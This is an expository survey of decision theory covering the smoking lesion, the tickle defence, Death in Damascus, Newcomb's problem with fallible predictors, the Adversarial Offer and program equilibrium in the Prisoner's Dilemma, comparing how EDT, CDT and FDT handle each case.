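Suppose smoking has a value of 10 and cancer a value of −100. An EDT agent that can't tell whether it has the urge can only compare smokers with abstainers. The lesion is present in 370 of the 500 smokers (74%) and 130 of the 500 abstainers (26%). Smoking therefore has an expected value of 10 − 74 = −64 and abstaining has −26, so the agent abstains. A CDT agent reasons that smoking can't give it the lesion, so it uses the overall lesion rate of 50% for both acts. It gets −40 for smoking and −50 for abstaining, and smokes. FDT also recommends smoking, because the agent's decision procedure has no influence on who gets cancer.

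If the EDT agent notices that it has the urge, only the first two rows of the table apply, and the share with the lesion is 90% in both. Smoking then has an expected utility of −80 and abstaining has −90, so the agent smokes. If it notices that it doesn't have the urge, smoking has an expected utility of 0 and abstaining has −10, so it smokes again. The urge is evidence of the lesion, but the agent already has that evidence when it chooses, and abstaining would not make the lesion any less likely.

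### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT generalise from this second calculation. A "tickle" is a signal that gives the agent as much evidence about the hidden cause as its act would. They say the tickle screens off the act, meaning that once the agent knows about the tickle, the act adds no evidence about the cause.

Ellery Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has such a signal in its own beliefs and desires. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) sets out three conditions the argument needs. The hidden cause must lead a rational person to the associated act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. She must believe that it works this way, and she must know what those beliefs and desires are. If T describes them, then P(lesion | smoke, T) = P(lesion | abstain, T), and EDT recommends the same act as CDT.

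David Lewis objected that something besides a person's beliefs and desires may influence her choices. Suppose the lesion also weakens the will, so that among 500 people with the same urge, 90% of those with the lesion smoke but only half of those without it do. Then 405 of the 430 smokers have the lesion (94%), against 45 of the 70 abstainers (64%). Smoking is worth about −84 and abstaining about −64, so EDT recommends abstaining even though the agent knows about its urge. With these payoffs, smoking is worth as much as avoiding ten points of cancer risk. EDT would therefore recommend smoking if knowing about the urge brought the difference between the two percentages below ten points, even if some correlation remained.

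Huttegger accepts that such influences are possible and that believing in them isn't irrational. But he says an agent who believes in them doesn't see herself as acting with "integrity", which would require her choice to come only from her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she endorses. On his account, EDT and CDT recommend different choices only for agents who expect to be less than fully effective.

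The agent may also have good reason to reject Eells's hypothesis about how the cause works. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) defines Newcomb's problem, where a predictor replaces the lesion, so that it excludes a tickle. Under this definition, nothing participants know about themselves, including an inclination they notice halfway through deliberating, can change how accurate they think the predictor is, given their choice. The tickle defence therefore doesn't help a participant who has strong evidence that their situation fits the definition.

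Introspection is the most doubtful of the requirements. Lewis pointed out that people can't always tell how strong their beliefs and desires are before they act. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, makes a similar point about institutions, which often hire outside auditors to find out how they make their own decisions. In reply, Huttegger cites Robert Stalnaker, who doubted that anyone could act on beliefs without having access to them, though he allowed that the access might be unconscious. This doesn't quite meet the objection, because a desire can affect the choice without being available to the part of the mind that estimates the chance of a lesion.

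Lewis concluded that the defence succeeds for fully rational agents, if rationality includes self-knowledge, but that decision theory should advise the rest of us too. Huttegger prefers to compare the two theories at their best. He notes that CDT is also demanding, because its users must identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships.

### The last step of deliberation

Even with perfect introspection, it matters when the agent learns its beliefs and desires. Its beliefs change as it deliberates, partly because it notices which way it is leaning, so knowing its initial motives may not tell it everything that its final choice would reveal. If it instead knows its final beliefs and desires, and its decision rule, it can work out what it will choose. EDT then has to evaluate the other act by conditioning on an event with probability zero, as in the example of the two bills.

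Brian Skyrms modelled how an agent's probabilities for its own acts change as it deliberates. Huttegger describes the model for Newcomb's problem, but it also applies to the smoking lesion problem, because in both problems one act is better whatever the hidden state, while the other is evidence of a better hidden state. Let p be the agent's probability that it will smoke. The agent raises p whenever smoking currently has the higher evidential value and lowers it whenever abstaining does. Following Eells, Skyrms assumed that the act provides less evidence about the hidden state as the agent becomes more certain that it will smoke, or more certain that it will abstain.

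With the payoffs above, smoking looks better whenever the gap between the two cancer risks is under ten points. Suppose the gap is 192·p(1 − p) points, which gives the table's 48 points when p is one half. An undecided agent sees a large gap and lowers p. At about 5.5%, the gap has shrunk to ten points and the two acts are tied. Any further drop in p makes smoking look better and pushes p back up, while any rise makes abstaining look better and pushes p back down, so the agent stays there. The agent is nearly certain that it will abstain, but it can't fully commit to abstaining. Only an agent that starts with p above about 94.5% becomes certain that it will smoke. Eells had assumed that deliberation would end with the act carrying no evidence, but in this model it usually doesn't.

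Eells responded by giving the agent an urgency to decide. Huttegger objects that this is a preference the agent's decision theory doesn't represent. He instead lets the agent keep examining its own attitudes even when the acts are tied. The evidential gap then keeps shrinking after p stops changing, so smoking becomes slightly better than abstaining and p climbs to one. The agent may lean towards abstaining for a while before it comes to favour smoking.

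This is a sensible account of deliberation, since a tie between two acts is no reason to stop thinking while there is more to learn. But the gap closes because Huttegger assumes the agent expects it to. The model therefore shows that deliberation won't get stuck if self-knowledge eventually catches up with the act. It can't show that self-knowledge will catch up, and Huttegger agrees that sometimes it won't.

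### Robots that don't know what they like

The original problem is also flawed in another way. Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* calls it ill-posed because EDT agents facing it would choose not to smoke, whether or not they had the lesion. The correlation between smoking and the lesion must then come from people who choose in some other way, and it isn't obvious what an EDT agent can learn about itself from their behaviour. Demski therefore designed a version in which the correlation can hold among EDT agents.

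A factory makes two kinds of robot in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1 because of the expense. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys all the smoke-lovers, whether they smoke or not. Each robot has a decision module that calculates the value of each act from the robot's true utilities. A separate module holds the robot's beliefs and can't access those utilities or observe the calculation, so a robot can find out which kind it is only by seeing what it does.

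Suppose these robots use EDT and smoke at random on 2% of occasions. The robots that dislike smoking never smoke otherwise. If the smoke-lovers also smoked only at random, smoking would be no evidence of destruction, and they would start. If they all smoked, smoking would be a near-certain sign of destruction, and they would stop. A commenter calculated that, with equal numbers of each kind, smoke-lovers end up smoking at one and a half times the random rate, or 3% of the time here. Three in five smoking robots are then smoke-lovers, so smoking is worth 10 − 60 = −50 to a smoke-lover. Abstaining is also worth about −50, because about half of the abstaining robots are smoke-lovers. The smoke-lovers therefore forgo a harmless pleasure 97% of the time to avoid learning that they will be destroyed, whereas smoke-lovers using CDT would smoke.

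Demski admits that this is a bad way to build an agent. He was testing the idea that EDT and CDT would agree if an agent could condition on every input to its own decision. Under this idea, when the agent can't do so, CDT corrects the resulting error by cutting the connections that full self-knowledge would have screened off. An updateless agent does no better here, because there is no state of greater ignorance from which it would choose better.

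Johannes Treutlein replied with different payoffs for the same robots, under which CDT does worse. The robots no longer care about being destroyed. Smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 if the hunter then destroys it, but −90 if it survives, because it becomes terribly ill. The other robots get −100 from smoking, and abstaining gives every robot 0. A smoke-lover using EDT reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so it is certain to be destroyed if it smokes. It therefore smokes and gains 10. A smoke-lover using CDT keeps its prior probability of one half, calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and abstains.

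Treutlein traced both failures to an inconsistency in the calculation. The robot treats its type as unknown, yet uses the utilities of its actual type even for the case where it is the other type. If it used each type's own utilities for that type's case, it would learn nothing about itself from its choice, and the problem would disappear. Another commenter defended CDT with the example of a sword that helps good people and torments evil ones. Someone who can't tell whether she is good or evil, and thinks that most people are evil, seems right to leave the sword alone. She might notice a warm feeling at the thought of picking it up, but noticing it would be introspection, which the robots don't have.

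The two robot cases are consistent with the claim that EDT and CDT agree for an agent that knows everything that influences its choice. They count against the stronger idea that CDT is always the right substitute when an agent lacks this self-knowledge. In Demski's case, an agent following EDT mistakes evidence for influence, and in Treutlein's, an agent following CDT ignores useful evidence.

A less contrived agent for whom CDT and EDT differ has proved hard to find. One commenter proposed a mission that pays 100 if it succeeds and costs 1,000 if it fails. The agent thinks its chance of success is 50%, but for a cost of 10 it can do a calculation that will change this to either 1% or 99%. CDT recommends calculating first, for an expected 34.5. The commenter argued that an EDT agent would usually calculate but would sometimes attempt the mission without calculating, because if it always calculated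 first, an attempt would be evidence that the odds had turned out to be good. Demski answered that an EDT agent conditions on everything it knows, including that it hasn't done the calculation, so an attempt wouldn't be evidence of good odds. The commenter withdrew the example as a problem for EDT, but still thought it showed roughly how badly designed an agent must be before the two theories differ.

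### Can an agent forecast a choice it is still making?

In Skyrms's model, the agent assigns a probability to its own act. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi denied that an agent can do this while it is still deliberating. Their claim covers only the current choice, so an agent may still predict today what it will choose next week.

One of their arguments starts from the link between probabilities and bets. If someone thinks rain is 70% likely, she should pay up to $7 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains. Suppose she is choosing between tea and coffee, and is offered a ticket that pays $10 if she has coffee. If the ticket costs $9, she can buy it, drink coffee and make a dollar. Whether she should do that depends on whether she would give up tea for a dollar. It doesn't depend on how likely she was to choose coffee, so the price she would pay doesn't measure a probability.

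They also argued that such probabilities would be useless for choosing. CDT's formula seems to bear this out. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the value of an act A as

U(A) = Σ P(K)·u(A, K),

where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. The probability of A doesn't appear.

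Levi also argued that if an agent is certain it will choose rationally, a theory of rational choice has no options left to rule out. Such an agent gives probability zero to every irrational option. Levi held that an act the agent is certain it won't perform isn't really open to it, so only rational options remain.

James Joyce replied in 2002 that the betting argument relies on a flawed account of how to measure belief. The bet on coffee gives the drinker a new reason to have coffee, so it changes the opinion it was supposed to measure. She may have had a perfectly good opinion about what she would do before anyone offered the bet. Wlodek Rabinowicz concluded that neither the betting argument nor the argument from uselessness rules out self-prediction. Alan Hájek went further in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, defending the probabilities agents assign to their own choices as rational.

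Joyce conceded that the probabilities an agent assigns to its own choices don't help to justify a choice. He argued that an agent needs them anyway, because it can't reach a deliberate decision without forming beliefs about what it will choose. Such beliefs are unusual because they are self-fulfilling. If I'm sure that I'll have coffee, that belief is part of what gets me to have it. This may explain why it seems odd to look for evidence about a choice I'm still making.

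Levi's own argument depends on the agent being certain that it is rational. An agent with even a slight doubt gives every option some probability, so all of them stay open. Hoang likewise lets his agents have probabilities for their own acts, but excludes zero and one so that they can condition on any act. That restriction seems enough to me. The objection that these probabilities are useless is weaker, since the probability of an act can affect U(A) through P(K) when the agent's choice is evidence about K.

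### Death in Damascus

Arbital's *Death in Damascus* describes a man in Damascus who learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death, who predicts very well, has already gone to the city where he predicted the man would be. If the man sees himself deciding to stay, he knows that Damascus is fatal and Aleppo is safe, and if he sees himself fleeing, the reverse is true.

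Let p be the man's probability that he will stay. If he fully trusts Death's predictive powers, p is also his probability that Death is in Damascus. Count survival as 1 and death as 0. CDT then values staying at 1 − p and fleeing at p, so whichever act he thinks more likely has the lower value. If he is 80% sure he'll stay, staying is worth 0.2 and fleeing 0.8, so he should flee. But as he becomes more confident that he'll flee, p falls, and once it is below one half he should stay.

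Skyrms's deliberator adjusts p a little at a time and stops at one half, where the two cities look equally good. The stopping point depends on the payoffs. If the journey reduces the value of fleeing by 0.1, to p − 0.1, the deliberator stops at p = 0.55.

Joyce requires the agent to get that far before acting. Under his Full Information principle, quoted in *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step*, an agent should act on its estimates only if they use all the freely available evidence about what its acts are likely to cause. The man's awareness that he is leaning towards Damascus is freely available evidence about where Death is, so the principle doesn't allow him to act at 80%. Brad Armendt allows the agent to stop deliberating early if continuing would take too many resources.

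When deliberation reaches its resting point, the man still has to go somewhere. In *Dicing with death*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that if deliberation ends in indecision, something other than deliberation must break the tie. Elsewhere Schwarz considers a reading on which the endpoint is only a state of belief. The man should give both options equal credence, and the model includes no chancy process that turns this into a choice. Some of Skyrms's remarks suggest this reading, and Frank Arntzenius endorses it, but Schwarz isn't sure what the man should then do. Once the man knows which way the tie has broken, he has a reason to change his mind, so the equilibrium is stable only if he doesn't find out.

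At equilibrium, the man also gives himself a 50% chance of surviving in either city, which can lead him to make bad choices. The article *death in damascus* records a case that Eliezer Yudkowsky put to Joyce, in which the man can buy for $1 a ticket that pays $11 if he survives. He expects to gain $4.50, so he buys it, but if Death never errs, the ticket never pays. In a version by Arif Ahmed, the man can pay a small fee to let a coin choose his city, and even Death can't predict the coin. Half of those who accept survive, but the man thinks his chance is already 50% without the coin, so he refuses to pay. EDT avoids both mistakes, because it has him expect to die in either city if he chooses for himself.

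Hoang shows that in some problems an agent has reason to change its choice whatever probabilities it gives its options. An agent must take one of n boxes. A predictor who knows the agent's probabilities puts a prize in the first box that the agent gives a probability of 1/n or less. Such a box always exists, and the agent can work out which it is. Yet it gives that box a probability of at most 1/n, so it must give a probability of at least 1 − 1/n (90% with ten boxes) to taking a box it knows is empty. If it becomes confident that it will take the full box, the predictor puts the prize in another one. In Damascus the advantage of switching shrinks smoothly to zero as p approaches one half, but here it stays at the full value of the prize, and the box worth switching to changes abruptly as the agent's probabilities change.

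This problem doesn't arise for AIXI, because its environment can respond to its actions but not to its uncertainty about them. Hoang concludes that for an agent whose environment can respond to that uncertainty, choosing the act with the best conditional expectation can't be an algorithm. It is a property that a decision procedure may have in some problems, but no procedure has it in all of them.

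## Does a predictor have to be perfect for its predictions to matter?

In Hoang's problem of the n boxes, the predictor knows every probability that the agent gives to its own choices. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor only has to guess what the agent will do. The agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected the agent to take both. Robert Nozick, who introduced the problem in print in 1969, thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right.

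### How accurate is accurate enough?

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let R be the probability that the prediction is right, whichever choice the agent makes. Under EDT, taking one box is worth R × 1,000,000, and taking both is worth (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Taking one box is therefore worth more when R is greater than 0.5005.

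EDT recommends taking one box even if the predictor is barely better than a coin. With the 99% predictor that Yudkowsky and Soares use in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), taking one box has an expected value of $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. At 51%, the figures are $510,000 and $491,000. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, the predictor would have to be right more than 55% of the time. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right 60% of the time, but Neal thinks many people would still take one.

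CDT recommends taking both boxes however accurate the predictor is. The opaque box is already full or empty, and in either case the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both. This is called a dominance argument because taking both boxes is better than taking one in every column of the table.

A perfect predictor rules out the $0 and the $1,001,000, since the agent can get these only if the prediction is wrong. Each column then has one possible outcome, so the dominance argument compares a possible outcome with an impossible one. A defender of the argument has to explain what "if I had taken both" means when the predictor could not have been wrong. The agent with the two bills had similar trouble evaluating an act that it provably wouldn't perform. At 99.9999% accuracy, all four outcomes are possible, so this difficulty disappears.

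For EDT, the advantage of taking one box is (2R − 1) × 1,000,000 − 1,000, which rises steadily from −$1,000 at R = 0.5 to $999,000 at R = 1, with no jump at R = 1. A perfect predictor passes the friction test for an EDT agent facing this problem, because the right choice with a nearly perfect predictor is also the right choice with a perfect one.

### Knowing less about oneself than an observer does

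Hoang derives a more general threshold by separating the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that decides. The belief-forming part can be uncertain about what the deciding part will do, and an outside observer may be less uncertain than it is.

In his version of the problem, the predictor calculates a probability ω that the agent will take one box. It then tosses a biased coin so that it fills the opaque box with probability ω. The agent believes that the predictor started from the same prior and has at least her data, so she would adopt ω as her own probability if she learned it. Until then, her probability p of taking one box is the average of the values she thinks ω might have, and σ² is their variance.

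Taking one box is evidence that ω is high. By Bayes' rule, the opaque box is full with probability p + σ²/p if she takes one box, and p − σ²/(1 − p) if she takes both. The difference between these is σ²/(p(1 − p)). She does at least as well by taking one box when

small prize / large prize ≤ σ² / (p(1 − p)).

Suppose p is one half, and she thinks the predictor's forecast is equally likely to be 40% or 60%. Then σ² is 0.01 and the right-hand side is 0.04, above the 0.001 on the left. The box is full with probability 52% if she takes one box and 48% if she takes both, so her expected winnings are $520,000 and $481,000 respectively. The two choices tie when the possible forecasts are about 48.4% and 51.6%. The box's contents then match her choice 50.05% of the time, the threshold derived above.

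The agent's uncertainty about her own choice is p(1 − p), and σ² measures how much of it she expects the predictor's extra data to remove. Hoang concludes that Newcomb's problem is about how much better an observer can forecast an agent than she can forecast herself. If the predictor knows nothing that she doesn't, σ² is zero and she should take both boxes. If the predictor is almost certain of her choice while she remains unsure, the ratio of σ² to p(1 − p) approaches one and she should take one box. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, she should take one box if she expects the extra data to remove more than a thousandth of her uncertainty, however sure of her choice she already is.

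Such an observer could be an ordinary person. A philosopher who has put the problem to many classes of students might forecast a new student's answer better than the student could, but the student would also know things that the philosopher doesn't. Hoang considers this mixed case the most realistic and leaves its analysis open.

### Agents that can work out the prediction

If the agent has all of the predictor's data, she can work out ω for herself. If the coin toss is also independent of her choice given what she knows, her choice no longer gives her any evidence about the box, and Hoang finds that she should take both boxes.

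An agent that knows the prediction can also make it wrong. Suppose a predictor has to announce its prediction, and an agent takes both boxes if it hears "one" and one box if it hears "both". Either announcement will be false however the predictor arrives at it, so more data or a faster computer wouldn't help. Neal points out that the same thing happens when both boxes are transparent, if someone takes both on seeing the million and only one on seeing an empty box. Someone who does the reverse makes every prediction right.

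The argument is called diagonal, after Georg Cantor's method of building a sequence that differs from every entry in a list. It applies to programs even if nobody announces the prediction. For any program P that predicts what other programs do, we can write a program D that obtains its own code by quining, runs P on that code, and does the opposite of what P predicts. If P gives an answer, it is wrong. P can avoid this by never answering, by being too slow or too well hidden for D to run, or by answering with a probability. Assuming a perfect predictor therefore also means assuming that the agent can't find out the prediction or won't defy it.

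D needs enough computing time to run P to the end. In the problem known as "agent simulates predictor", the agent has this advantage but is trying to make money, not to contradict the prediction. The predictor has a modest time limit and the agent has a much larger one, so the agent runs the predictor's program and learns whether the opaque box is full. Either way, it gains another $1,000 by taking both boxes. But the predictor can tell, without simulating the agent, that it will take both boxes whatever it learns, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a much simpler program that always takes one box gets $1,000,000.

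Unlike D, this agent is very easy to predict, and it loses the million because of its extra computing power. It would do better under a policy of taking one box whatever the simulation showed. An updateless agent would choose that policy if it chose before running the simulation. But choosing a policy also takes some computing, and the problem doesn't determine when the agent should stop. Hoang notes that computational limits add a kind of uncertainty that the Bayesian framework can't represent by itself, but he doesn't analyse their consequences for Newcomb's problem.

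### Simulation, proof and statistics

A predictor can work by running a copy of the agent. Its prediction is exact if the agent is a deterministic program, the copy receives the same inputs, and the run finishes in time.

Instead of running the agent, a predictor in Newcomb's problem can search for a proof that the agent takes one box, and fill the opaque box only if it finds one. This may be much quicker. If the predictor's axioms are sound, it never fills the box for an agent that takes both, so no agent can win $1,001,000. It may still fail to find a proof for an agent that takes one box, and that agent then gets nothing.

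A statistical predictor works from what similar agents have done, and may have no information about how the agent it is predicting reasons. A simulator or a prover works from that agent's own code. A statistical predictor could be as accurate as a poor simulator, but in a paper of August 2026, Neal argues that how many boxes to take depends on whether the prediction is based on other agents' choices or on the agent's own code.

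### A predictor that someone could build

Neal, a statistician, starts by listing what a valid Newcomb problem requires. The participants are people, and they don't all choose alike. The predictor is part of the physical world and makes its prediction before the participant chooses. The participant then has ample time to think. The predictor is equally accurate about those who take one box and those who take both. Participants know its accuracy, care only about the money, and play once. The most demanding condition rules out a "tickle" by requiring that a participant's self-knowledge can't affect their trust in the prediction.

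His predictor sorts people into groups. In one example, 80% of the population is in a group where 5% take one box, and the other 20% is in a group where 55% do. If the predictor always predicts the more common choice in a person's group, it correctly predicts 73% of the people who take one box and 89% of those who take both. To make these figures equal, it can predict one box for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger group. It then correctly predicts 77% of the people who make each choice.

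The predictor also has to find out how people in each group behave when they believe the game is real. Neal proposes showing a sample of them faked evidence that the predictor has a certain accuracy, and recording what they do. If the predictor can't achieve that accuracy given their choices, it tries a lower figure on a new sample. Eventually the claimed accuracy should match what it can achieve, so later participants' beliefs about its accuracy will be true. For practical, ethical and financial reasons, Neal doesn't expect anyone to carry out the scheme, but it needs no new technology.

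An experiment that Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992 suggests that people's choices in Newcomb's problem can be predicted with modest accuracy. They told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers in the same session, and 65% took one box. The program didn't exist, and the prizes were worth about a dollar. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have been right about 70% of the time for each choice. That figure probably overstates the rule's accuracy, because they tested the rule on the same 40 people they had used to choose it.

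Participants' knowledge of themselves is a harder obstacle. Someone who knows that she is in the larger group, and how the predictor treats that group, knows that the opaque box has a 13.9% chance of being full whatever she does. EDT then also recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds this flaw in a published story about a seer who asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. The contestant knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can deduce that the opaque box is empty.

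The predictor can avoid the problem by keeping its method secret or by using groups that people can't place themselves in, such as groups based on brain volume or gene variants. Private knowledge can still weaken a participant's trust in the prediction. In one of Neal's models, the predictor is right 70% of the time, but someone who knows she has a trait that only a fifth of participants share should put its accuracy in her own case at about 56%. That estimate violates his condition, although it is still well above EDT's threshold.

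### Why Neal takes both boxes

Neal builds his case in steps, starting from the smoking lesion problem, where almost everyone agrees that one should smoke. He first changes the story so that the lesion affects how people decide rather than what they want. Everyone now wants to smoke and knows the facts, but people with the lesion tend to use a decision rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. The urge to smoke no longer reveals who has the lesion, so the tickle defence fails and EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal would still smoke, because abstaining doesn't remove a lesion.

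He next considers an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everybody. It fills all the opaque boxes if most people take one box, and none of them otherwise. Participants know that the share of people who take one box is either 80% or 20%, and initially consider these equally likely. If someone who sees herself as typical takes one box, she should then be 80% confident that the share is 80% and therefore that her box is full. EDT therefore recommends taking one box. But either everyone's opaque box contains a million dollars or no one's does, so people who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than people who take one.

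In the ordinary problem, people who take one box end up richer on average. With the 77% predictor, they average $770,000, while those who take both average $231,000. One-boxers traditionally taunt their opponents by asking, "Why ain'cha rich?" Neal's model offers a good answer. Within each group, everybody has the same chance of finding the box full, so those who take both average $1,000 more. People who take one box are richer overall because more of them come from the group that the predictor favours, and changing one's choice doesn't change one's group.

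A participant usually won't know which group she is in, or why it matters. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading, diet and perhaps their attitude to boxes. The predictor there may be using library records or bowling scores. Neal thinks that if the participant knew exactly how her choice was connected to other people's, she would clearly take both boxes. Since this is true of every possible connection, she should also take both when she doesn't know which one is real.

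The philosopher Arif Ahmed rejects this last step. Before the participant learns about the connection, her choice is evidence about the box, and afterwards it isn't, so he sees no inconsistency in choosing differently. Neal replies with the lesion that affects decision rules. He says that EDT would have someone pay to learn whether she has it and then smoke whatever the result, which he calls clearly irrational. But EDT doesn't seem to recommend this. With the payoffs used earlier for the smoking lesion, abstaining without a test is worth −26, while taking a free test and then smoking is worth −40, so EDT would refuse even a free test. Neal could instead object to this refusal of free information, which is awkward in a different way.

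His voting example is more effective. A selfish voter supports the liberal candidate but is conscientious, a trait more common among conservatives. She takes her decision to vote as a sign that other conscientious people will vote. EDT then recommends that she stay home, because her voting would be evidence of higher turnout among conservatives.

### You might be the simulation

Neal doesn't think statistics could predict people's choices with 99.99% accuracy. A participant's choice may depend on whether an old memory surfaces or a pencil breaks during a calculation. The predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts and the room in detail to foresee such things. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On this view, the simulated participant is conscious, and a participant can't tell whether she is the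 original or the copy.

She therefore gives each possibility a probability of one half. If she is the original, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the copy, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the original's box. Even under CDT, taking one box has an expected advantage of

½ × (−1,000) + ½ × 1,000,000 = $499,500.

This assumes that the copy cares what the original wins. A copy who didn't care would choose as if she were the original, and CDT would again recommend both boxes. Neal finds this indifference bizarre, since neither the copy nor the original knows which one she is.

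Neal also considers a predictor that runs three simulations of a person and predicts whatever most of them choose. If the person and her copies can randomise independently, each does best to take one box with a probability of about 99.983%. A single copy taking both boxes doesn't change the majority, so the original can occasionally take both at almost no risk. This adds eight cents to the expected million dollars. The gain is trivial, but Neal takes the result to refute the idea that a person and her copies necessarily make the same choice.

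Neal thinks CDT recommends taking both boxes against a rough predictor and one box against a nearly perfect one. The recommendation depends on how the predictor works, and accuracy matters only as evidence of that. He doubts that anyone could simulate a human being so well, and current physics rules out a perfect copy. A program on an ordinary computer is easy to copy exactly, especially if its surroundings are artificial too. Neal sets this case aside because he isn't sure that the right decision for an AI is also right for a person, but it is the central case for agent foundations, whose agents are mostly programs.

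### Choosing for every copy

Functional decision theory recommends taking one box without requiring the agent to wonder whether it is the predictor's copy. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the predictor builds an accurate model of the agent, so that the model and the agent compute the same function. An FDT agent considers what would follow from each possible output of that function. If the output were "one box", the model would have produced it too, and the predictor would have filled the opaque box. On this view, a prediction matters when it depends on the same computation as the choice.

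Yudkowsky and Soares count it in their theory's favour that its followers get rich. Schwarz thinks this proves nothing, because the predictor rewards people for being irrational. He holds that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, even though most people who take both leave with only $1,000.

A rough predictor also makes it unclear whether FDT gives a definite answer. Neal's statistical predictor has no model of the participant, so perhaps FDT recommends taking both boxes. Its followers would then leave with less on average than those who take one box, and the argument from riches would count against FDT as well. Alternatively, an FDT agent might imagine the earlier participants choosing differently along with it, since they had decision procedures too, which Neal calls a "rather extravagant hypothetical".

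The uncertainty matters because one box may hold a thousand times as much as the other. Suppose that changing the output of the agent's function would change the prediction with probability s. Taking one box then gains an average of s × 1,000,000 and costs 1,000, so an FDT agent should take one box if s is greater than 0.001. Now suppose a predictor starts with one question about the agent's education, then adds a personality test, a brain scan and finally a full simulation. At some point s rises above 0.001, and FDT needs a rule for when that happens. The predictor's accuracy doesn't determine s, because a shared upbringing can make predictions accurate even if s is zero. Assuming exact copies avoids the question, so this idealisation hides more of a difficulty for FDT than for EDT.

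### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses a fallible predictor to argue against CDT, whereas the cases so far were problems for theories that recommend one box. In the paper's "Adversarial Offer", a buyer may purchase one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not purchase. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows this and can't choose at random.

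The seller can't have expected the buyer to purchase both boxes, so at least one of them contains $3. The buyer's probabilities that each box is full must therefore add up to at least one, so at least one of those probabilities is one half or more. A CDT buyer values that box at $1.50 or more, because buying it can't change what is inside, and so pays the $1 price. But the seller foresees the purchase three times in four and leaves that box empty, so it contains an average of 25% of $3, or $0.75, and the buyer loses an average of $0.25 per purchase. An EDT buyer values each box at $0.75 and declines.

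The seller makes a profit whenever she is right more than two thirds of the time. She doesn't need a simulation or any special insight into the buyer's reasoning, and if she is wrong one time in four, she earns less but still profits. CDT's losses in Newcomb's problem are easier to excuse, because that predictor gives money away for no obvious reason, whereas the seller has a motive to set up the game.

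Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* describes a second version, which replaces the average loss with a certain one. The buyer can first pay $0.20 to avoid seeing the boxes. A CDT buyer who knows he would otherwise buy a box and lose $0.25 on average will pay the $0.20, though he could have kept his money by declining both the opt-out and the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a diachronic Dutch book, a series of choices at different times that together guarantee a loss even though the agent's theory recommends each one.

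The ban on choosing at random matters because a buyer who tossed a coin that the seller couldn't predict would pick a full box at least half the time and gain at least 50 cents on average. The seller might still predict whether he would use a coin, though, and she could deter him by leaving both boxes empty whenever she expected him to.

Neal suspects that banning random choice makes the problem impossible to set up without fantastic technology. A CDT buyer who settles on one option has reason to prefer the other, like the man in Damascus. In a related problem with the same instability, Neal imagines a participant who has a button for switching between two options and a clock that will stop at an unknown moment. The participant keeps pressing the button, so the final choice depends on exactly when the clock stops. Nobody could predict that choice from group statistics, so a ban on random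 choice would amount to a ban on using CDT.

This argument seems likely to carry over to the Adversarial Offer for a buyer who keeps reconsidering, though Neal hasn't shown that it does. If the buyer's last switch is effectively random, the seller is right only half the time, and she needs to be right two thirds of the time. A buyer who acts on his first estimate lacks this protection, because he takes whichever box initially looks more likely to be full, and a seller who has watched enough people do this can learn to predict his choice.

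## Can programs still cooperate when proofs are short and code is partly hidden?

In the Adversarial Offer, the seller predicts the buyer, but the buyer doesn't predict the seller. When two programs can read each other's source code, each can try to predict the other and base its choice on what it finds. Researchers usually study this situation with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

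| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, a player who defects gains 1 and costs the other player 2. If p is the probability that a player cooperates and q the probability that the other one does, the player's expected payoff is

1 − p + 2q.

A player therefore gains by cooperating only if doing so raises the other player's probability of cooperating by more than one half. When the players can't observe each other, neither player's choice affects the other's, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices where neither player gains by changing only its own).

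In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz modified the game so that players submit programs to play for them. Each program receives the other's source code and returns an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own program.

The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. It gets its own code by quining. If both players submit CliqueBot, they get 2 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets at most 1, because CliqueBot defects. Even a causal decision theorist has reason to submit CliqueBot against CliqueBot, since the choice of program affects what the opponent does.

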